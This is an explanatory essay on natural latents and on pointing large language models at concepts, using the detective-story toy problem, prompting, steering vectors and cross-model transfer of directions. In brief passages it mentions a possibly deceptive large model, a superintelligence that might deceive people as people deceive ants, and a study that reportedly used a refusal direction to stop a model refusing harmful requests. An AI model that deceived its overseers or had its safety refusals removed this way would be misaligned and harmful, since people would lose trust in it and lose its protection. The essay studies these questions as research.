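- Mediation: p(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = p(X₁ | Λ) · p(X₂ | Λ). For someone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both close to zero. Either part alone is enough to work out Λ, with H measuring the remaining uncertainty in bits.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is the standard example. One can estimate it precisely from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and distant chunks have almost nothing else in common.

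The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, that they agree on how to divide the world into those two parts, and that both their latent variables satisfy mediation. Under these assumptions, Alice's guarantee holds if and only if her variable also satisfies redundancy.

In the proof, Bob's variable mediates between X₁ and X₂, so anything they have in common must pass through it. Alice's natural latent can be determined from either part, so it is something they have in common, and Bob's variable must determine it. Conversely, if Alice's variable is a function of any mediating variable Bob could choose, it must satisfy redundancy, because X₁ and X₂ each trivially mediate and her variable must be a function of each. If the conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty about Alice's variable given Bob's is at most the mediation error plus twice the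 redundancy error.

### A shelf of detective stories

*Natural Latents: The Concepts* describes the general statistical properties of dogs as a natural latent between two large random sets of dogs. Similarly, if 2,000 detective stories were randomly split in half, the natural latent Λ between the halves would be the general properties of detective fiction, such as how often a body turns up in the first chapter.

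Wentworth and Lorell's coin example fits this property well. Someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two sets of 1,000. If each flip stands for a book and each set for half of the shelf, heads means a book has an early body. From one half of the shelf, a reader can almost always tell whether most books in the other half have an early body, with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. Any variable that mediates between the halves must therefore determine the answer to within about 0.12 bits.

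The yes-or-no answer doesn't mediate, though. It is "yes" both for a genre with early bodies in 60% of its books and for one with 90%, so even when the answer is known, the books on the left still help to predict those on the right. The exact percentage mediates, but it can't be determined exactly from either half. If the true figure is 60%, an estimate from 1,000 books will typically be off by about 1.5 percentage points. Rounding the figure more coarsely makes the two halves more likely to give the same result, but leaves more of the connection between them unexplained.

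Book series cause a similar conflict. If both halves contain Poirot novels, one novel helps predict the others in ways the genre doesn't account for, so Λ would have to include Poirot. But if a detective appears in only two books, both may be in the left half, and then the right half contains no information about him.

A more serious difficulty for the puzzle is that the books on the shelf have to be selected somehow. Suppose LDA selects them, and a quarter are courtroom dramas and memoirs, as in the filtering example. Both halves of the shelf will then give nearly the same statistics for this mixture, including the quarter that doesn't belong, and the mixture's properties will satisfy the two conditions about as well as those of pure detective fiction would. Natural latents can describe what the books on a shelf share, but the conditions won't remove LDA's mistakes from the shelf.

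### When the two models predict differently

One can also split a single novel in half. In LDA's model, words are independent given the book's topic shares, so the shares mediate perfectly between the halves. Each half has tens of thousands of words, enough to estimate the shares closely. Within LDA's model, the topic shares, including the detective topic's, are therefore together very close to a natural latent. If LDA and GPT predicted the same text, the theorem would imply that the detective topic's share is a function of GPT's latent variables.

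The theorem first assumes that the two models make the same predictions, and they don't, because LDA ignores the plot. The theorem allows Alice and Bob to disagree about observables outside the ones it is applied to, so one could restrict it to something LDA predicts well, such as the frequencies of common words. Even there, the two models would agree only approximately.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that two agents can approximately agree in their predictions but have very different natural latents. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are strings of a million random bits each. Alice is almost certain that X₂ is a copy of X₁ and gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to their being unrelated. Bob is almost certain that they are unrelated and gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to X₂ being a copy. Their predictions differ by only about 50 bits under the usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence.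 Yet Alice's natural latent is the entire string, while Bob's is empty, so the two latents differ by a million bits.

Some readers doubted that this was a defect. One pointed out that a single clever experiment can change how neuroscientists divide up brain activity, so a small amount of evidence *should* sometimes change a person's concepts. Another reply was that Alice and Bob hold radically different beliefs, and that people and language models probably don't differ in this way. The post also describes another way to construct the latents, under which Alice and Bob agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of a latent implies about the strings. An addition from July 2024 proves a general bound for that construction, but the bound gets worse as the number of variables grows, and the post calls it mediocre.

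*Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* calls tiny mixtures the main remaining loophole and notes that two agents who differ in this way could in principle settle the difference by experiment, because the agents predict different results. People can run such experiments with an AI system, up to a point. But in the puzzle, LDA is fixed, and an LDA that had learned to predict as well as GPT would no longer be a crude model.

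For human values, redundancy may be the harder condition to meet. Nothing the customers can observe determines whether their names are on the spacecraft, so the theorem offers no guarantee for the kind of variable that makes the pointers problem difficult. Where the guarantee does hold, it establishes only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell say that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents. This is the practical task in experiments on translating concepts between models.

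### Too few worked examples

*A Test Suite for Concepts*, a June 2026 LessWrong post by someone studying the theory, criticizes Wentworth and Lorell for reusing the same few examples, such as gases, dogs, trees and biased coins, and for connecting them too loosely to the mathematics. They very rarely discuss friendship, loyalty or goodness, although much of the debate is about such values. The post proposes testing each new result on a standard set of concepts, from oranges and a particular dog called Fido to monogamy and consciousness.

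Commenters added cases that look difficult. Chairs vary greatly in shape, and may have in common only that one person can sit on them. Detective fiction could be partly like this, if it is united by how people write and read it. One commenter suggested honesty. Few people would call it dishonest to deceive ants with poisoned bait, and the commenter worried that a superintelligent system might regard people the way people regard ants. Someone replied that the word "honesty" includes a moral judgment. An ambush in war is plainly deceptive, yet people hesitate to call it dishonest because they think it can be justified. If that is right, a system can't first learn what honesty is and then learn that people value it, and Wentworth's distinction between values and their inputs is less clear than it looks.

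## Pointing inside the large model: prompts and translated directions, 2022 to 2026

Anyone can now get a detective story from a language model by asking for one. This has been common since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it makes Wentworth's puzzle look solved without LDA.

### Why asking works

The words "detective story" appear throughout the text that language models learn from, in blurbs, reviews, library catalogues and introductions to the stories. To predict what comes after those words, a model has to learn what people apply them to. The phrase is therefore a pointer whose accuracy depends on how readers use it and how well the model has learned that usage, not on LDA's errors. A model trained only on prediction might continue "Write a detective story" with the next exercise on a school worksheet. Later training in following instructions makes the model treat the phrase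 as a request.

But the puzzle starts with a rough, unnamed cluster. Someone does look through LDA's topics and recognise the one for detective stories, but once that person types "detective story" into the large model, the pointer comes from their own vocabulary and LDA is unnecessary. The same shortcut would work for human values only if the everyday use of some phrase already picked out the right thing. "Human values" is a poor candidate because people use it in contradictory ways.

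A procedure closer to the puzzle would be to show GPT some of the books that LDA flagged and ask for another of the same kind. If those books included courtroom dramas, GPT could reasonably generalize to crime, and someone who already knew the intended theme would have to notice the mistake.

### How a steering vector works

A steering vector can pick out a concept from examples alone, with no name in the prompt. At each layer, a language model represents each token of the text as a list of numbers, its activations. The list has 2,304 entries in Google's Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters and 3,584 in the one with 9 billion. The simplest recipe averages the activations over texts that have the property (m⁺) and over texts that lack it (m⁻), and subtracts:

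v = m⁺ − m⁻

While the model writes, one adds this direction to its activations h with a chosen strength α:

h′ = h + α · v / ‖v‖

Suppose a model has only three activations per token. They average (4, 1, 6) on detective stories and (1, 1, 2) on other books, so the difference v is (3, 0, 4), which has length 5. A strength of 5 means adding a vector of length 5 in this direction, which is v itself, so activations of (2, 2, 1) become (5, 2, 5). The later layers then proceed as if the text so far had been more like a detective story.

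If LDA chooses the examples, the effect of its mistakes depends on what kind they are. Suppose a quarter of the flagged books are ordinary books picked at random. The average of all the flagged books is then (3.25, 1, 5), and the difference is (2.25, 0, 3), which is shorter than before but points in the same direction. If the wrong quarter instead consists of courtroom dramas, with an average of (4, 5, 6), the difference becomes (3, 1, 4), and the vector also pushes towards whatever the second number represents, perhaps lawyers. LDA's errors are systematic, so averaging does not remove them as it would random errors.

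An early experiment represented each genre only by a set of stories. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) averaged a model's activations over fantasy, science fiction or sports stories, then subtracted its average over general training text to get a vector for the genre. Without the subtraction, the words closest to the vector in GPT-2 XL were the same for all three genres, starting with "unthinkable" and "enormous". With it, the fantasy vector was closest to "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical".

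They then cut stories in half and had GPT-2 Small continue them while steering it towards another genre. Words typical of the new genre became more frequent. But as with topic coherence, a word count can't show whether the plot changed, and the continuations were only 80 tokens long.

### Prompting compared with steering

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison of the two kinds of pointer. It tested them on the 2B and 9B Gemma models with 500 concepts. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction from a description of the concept. For steering, the researchers computed vectors from 144 short examples per concept, half of which contained the concept, and tuned the strength for each concept. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score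 was the harmonic mean of the three, so it was zero if any of them was zero.

Prompting averaged 0.89 and the difference-of-averages vector 0.24. A more elaborate vector, trained both to detect the concept and to steer, reached 0.54. Prompting scored much higher on the larger model (about 1.07) than on the smaller one (about 0.71), while simple steering scored about the same on both.

The ranking was different for recognising a concept in a given text. The score for this task is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, and the simple vector scored 0.942 and prompting 0.929. Even a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, though Wu and colleagues note that it exploits statistical quirks of machine-written examples. A direction can identify a concept quite well and still be a poor way to make the model write about it. Stronger steering with any of the methods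 they tested made the answers less relevant to the instruction.

These results suggest that prompting works better than steering wherever a good description exists. They aren't a fair test of steering on the puzzle, because a language model wrote the training examples from the same descriptions, and examples chosen by LDA would be worse.

### A proposal to translate the direction

A later comment on *Toy Problem* suggests finding the direction in a small model and carrying it over to a large one. The comment mentions Vicuna-13B, a model released in 2023, so it dates from that year or later. It proposes three steps:

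1. Find a "detective story vector" in GPT-2 small and check that it makes the model write more detective stories.
2. Learn a linear map from the activations at layer 3 of GPT-2 small's 12 layers to those at layer 12 of GPT-2 XL's 48, a quarter of the way through each model. This is called model stitching.
3. Pass the vector through the map, add the result to GPT-2 XL's activations, and see whether GPT-2 XL also writes more detective stories.

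The detour is there because a vector found directly in a powerful model might not do what people wanted, for instance if the model is deceptive. The commenter argued that if the translated vector worked, that would be good evidence that the large model had really been steered. Nobody would have optimised the vector or the map for that result, so it would have to come from structure that the two models share. The commenter expected GPT-2 small to be too weak and suggested translating from GPT-2 XL to Vicuna-13B instead.

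The argument does rule out one kind of false success, in which someone tries vectors in the large model until one happens to produce detective stories. But there is a more mundane explanation for why translation should work. Suppose the map, a matrix A plus a fixed offset p, predicts the large model's activations well on every text:

A · h_small + p ≈ h_large

Averaging this over the detective stories and over the other books and subtracting, the offset cancels and

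A · (m⁺_small − m⁻_small) ≈ m⁺_large − m⁻_large

The translated vector is therefore approximately what running the same books through the large model would have produced. If LDA chose the books and a quarter of them were courtroom dramas, both vectors would tilt towards lawyers, and a good translation would preserve that error along with the concept.

The translated vector can differ from the large model's own vector only where the large model represents something that the linear map can't predict from the small model. This difference might offer some protection against deception, if whatever makes the large model deceptive has no counterpart in the small model. But the translated vector would also lose any finer distinction between detective stories and courtroom dramas that only the large model represents.

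The large model's later layers might still make the notion more precise after the vector is added, turning a crude push towards crime into a proper detective plot. In the PPLM experiments with GPT-2, changing the activations did bring in related words that were not on the list. But the commenter's test, an increase in detective stories, would not detect such an improvement, because detective stories could become more common along with courtroom dramas.

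### Transfer in the Gemma and Pythia models

Two groups published experiments of this kind in June 2025. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) ran ten million tokens of general text through base models of the same two Gemma sizes and fitted the map that brought the small model's activations closest to the large one's. A translated "dog" direction made the larger model continue an unrelated sentence with text about a dog-catcher and a puppy.

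In their main test, they computed a refusal direction from 128 harmless instructions and 128 harmful requests, used it to stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and had GPT-4.1 rate the answers. The translated direction had the same effect as the larger model's own. The two directions also shifted the larger model's answers on multiple-choice tasks in similar ways, with a high correlation on most tasks.

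Bello and colleagues thus found that the small model's notion was about as good as the large model's. They couldn't have found it to be better on the multiple-choice tasks, because they measured success there by agreement with the large model's own vector and would have counted any improvement as a discrepancy.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps in both directions at once and penalised them for failing to undo each other. They first tested the maps by starting to process a text in one model and finishing in the other. GPT-2 small has an average prediction error (loss) of 3.07 and GPT-2 medium 2.77. Starting in the small model and finishing in the medium one gave 3.08, so the medium model's later layers did not improve the predictions. With Gemma, the combination did worse than either model alone. Steering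 is less restrictive, because the large model keeps its own activations and a vector is only added to them.

They also transferred probes, simple classifiers that detect a property from a model's activations. A probe trained on Pythia-70M, a very small open model, and applied to Pythia-160M through the map was about as accurate on average as one trained on Pythia-160M. Again, the two models' notions of the property were similar, and the larger model's was no better.

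Their steering test made Gemma answer in another language, using 163 prompts that contained no instruction to do so. The table gives the share of answers in the target language for six of the 20 languages.

| Language | 2B with its own vector | 9B with its own vector | 9B with the 2B's vector, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 80% | 69% |
| French | 83% | 9% | 69% |
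| Italian | 69% | 7% | 56% |
| Swedish | 69% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 87% | 4% |

Across all 20 languages, the translated vectors worked 22% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the 9B model's own vectors. The translated vectors failed almost completely for twelve languages, and transfer worked better for languages common in web text.

The large model's low figure for French more likely reflects a bad vector than a poor concept of French, even though the small model's pointer looks better for both French and Italian. A model that writes German 85% of the time under steering can surely write French. The translated French vector also worked less often in the large model than the original did in the small one. French has no equivalent of the courtroom drama, because an answer is either in French or it isn't, which leaves little room for a more precise notion.

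Using the pair of GPT-2 models, Chen and colleagues also separated features that respond to a sentence's structure from those that respond to its meaning. Structural features mostly transferred fairly well, while features for meaning tended to transfer either very well or badly. They suggest that larger models may use much of their extra capacity for increasingly specific meanings. If so, the large model's advantage on detective stories may lie in directions that a small model can't supply.

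### Transfer up to 235 billion parameters

The largest transfer so far is in *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026), which used Qwen3 models. These models write out their reasoning before they answer and often stop to recheck it. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, Vitenko built a direction that makes the model continue its reasoning instead of expressing doubt. A pair of auxiliary models described the activations in words at 35 points in one solution and rebuilt activations from those words. Vitenko replaced each predicted doubt in the descriptions with a predicted next step, then averaged the resulting changes in the rebuilt activations.

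Maps fitted on matching activations then transferred the direction to models with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters. In the table, savings are in generated tokens and accuracy changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Tokens saved, 400 MATH questions | Accuracy change, same questions | Accuracy change, 128 competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 30.2% | −2.1 | −7.0 |
| 8B | 31.9% | −0.1 | −3.2 |
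| 30B | 30.2% | −0.6 | −5.4 |
| 235B | 35.1% | −0.8 | −5.6 |

Random directions sent through the same maps made the answers longer, so the savings come from the direction itself. The similar savings across models are less informative, because Vitenko tuned the strength for each larger model and, among the settings that kept accuracy acceptable, chose the one whose saving was closest to the small model's.

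The translated direction also beat difference-of-averages vectors built in the larger models, with 31.9% against 26.7% on the 8B model, but the two were built by different methods. When Vitenko used the difference of averages for both, the 8B model's own vector did somewhat better, saving 26.7% against 22.0% for the one translated from the 1.7B model.

The competition problems come closest to testing the precision requirement. An ideal direction would remove useless checks and keep those that catch mistakes. The small model's direction evidently removes some useful checks too, or harms the reasoning in some other way. If the larger models had refined the notion, the loss of accuracy should have shrunk with size. It was clearly smaller only in the 8B model, where some loss remained. Vitenko could not establish that the lost checks caused the drop, so the result only suggests that a large model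 can inherit a crude pointer's faults.

### How far this carries over to the puzzle

All of these transfers were within one family of models, whose members share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Bello and colleagues call transfer between families an open problem, and they don't know whether a model with 100 million parameters could steer one with 70 billion. Going from GPT-2 XL to Vicuna-13B would require transfer between families.

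Fitting a map also requires activations from both models on the same text. LDA has no layers, but it gives 80 topic shares for each book, and one could fit a map from those to GPT's average activations on the same book. The map would turn the detective topic into a direction in GPT. Since courtroom dramas also score high on that topic, the direction would point partly towards them.

Steering is also unreliable. Braun (2025) studied 36 behaviours of the chat model Llama 2 7B in the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, and found that vectors work best when the individual examples all give roughly the same direction. A vector that works on average can have no effect, or the opposite effect, on some inputs. Braun's explanation is that a single straight direction is often a bad approximation to how the model represents the behaviour. Detective fiction could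 easily have this problem if moving from other books towards a cozy village mystery changes the activations differently from moving towards a hardboiled one.

Braun also found that differently worded training prompts produced vectors that pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well. Two vectors can therefore both make a model write more detective stories while representing different notions of a detective story.

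Nobody appears to have published a test of Wentworth's exact problem, with LDA and a GPT-like model. The thread under *Toy Problem* contains proposals but no results. The experiment would be fairly inexpensive now. Readers could judge the finished stories without knowing which method produced them, and count both the courtroom dramas and the unusual detective stories that LDA tends to miss. Running the same books directly through the large model would provide a baseline for any translated direction. The hard part would be keeping the genre's name out of the experiment, since a model that recognises the genre from a few examples could fall back on everything it has read about "detective stories". A genuine pattern that people have not yet named would make a stricter test, but the readers would need some other way to know which stories belong to it.
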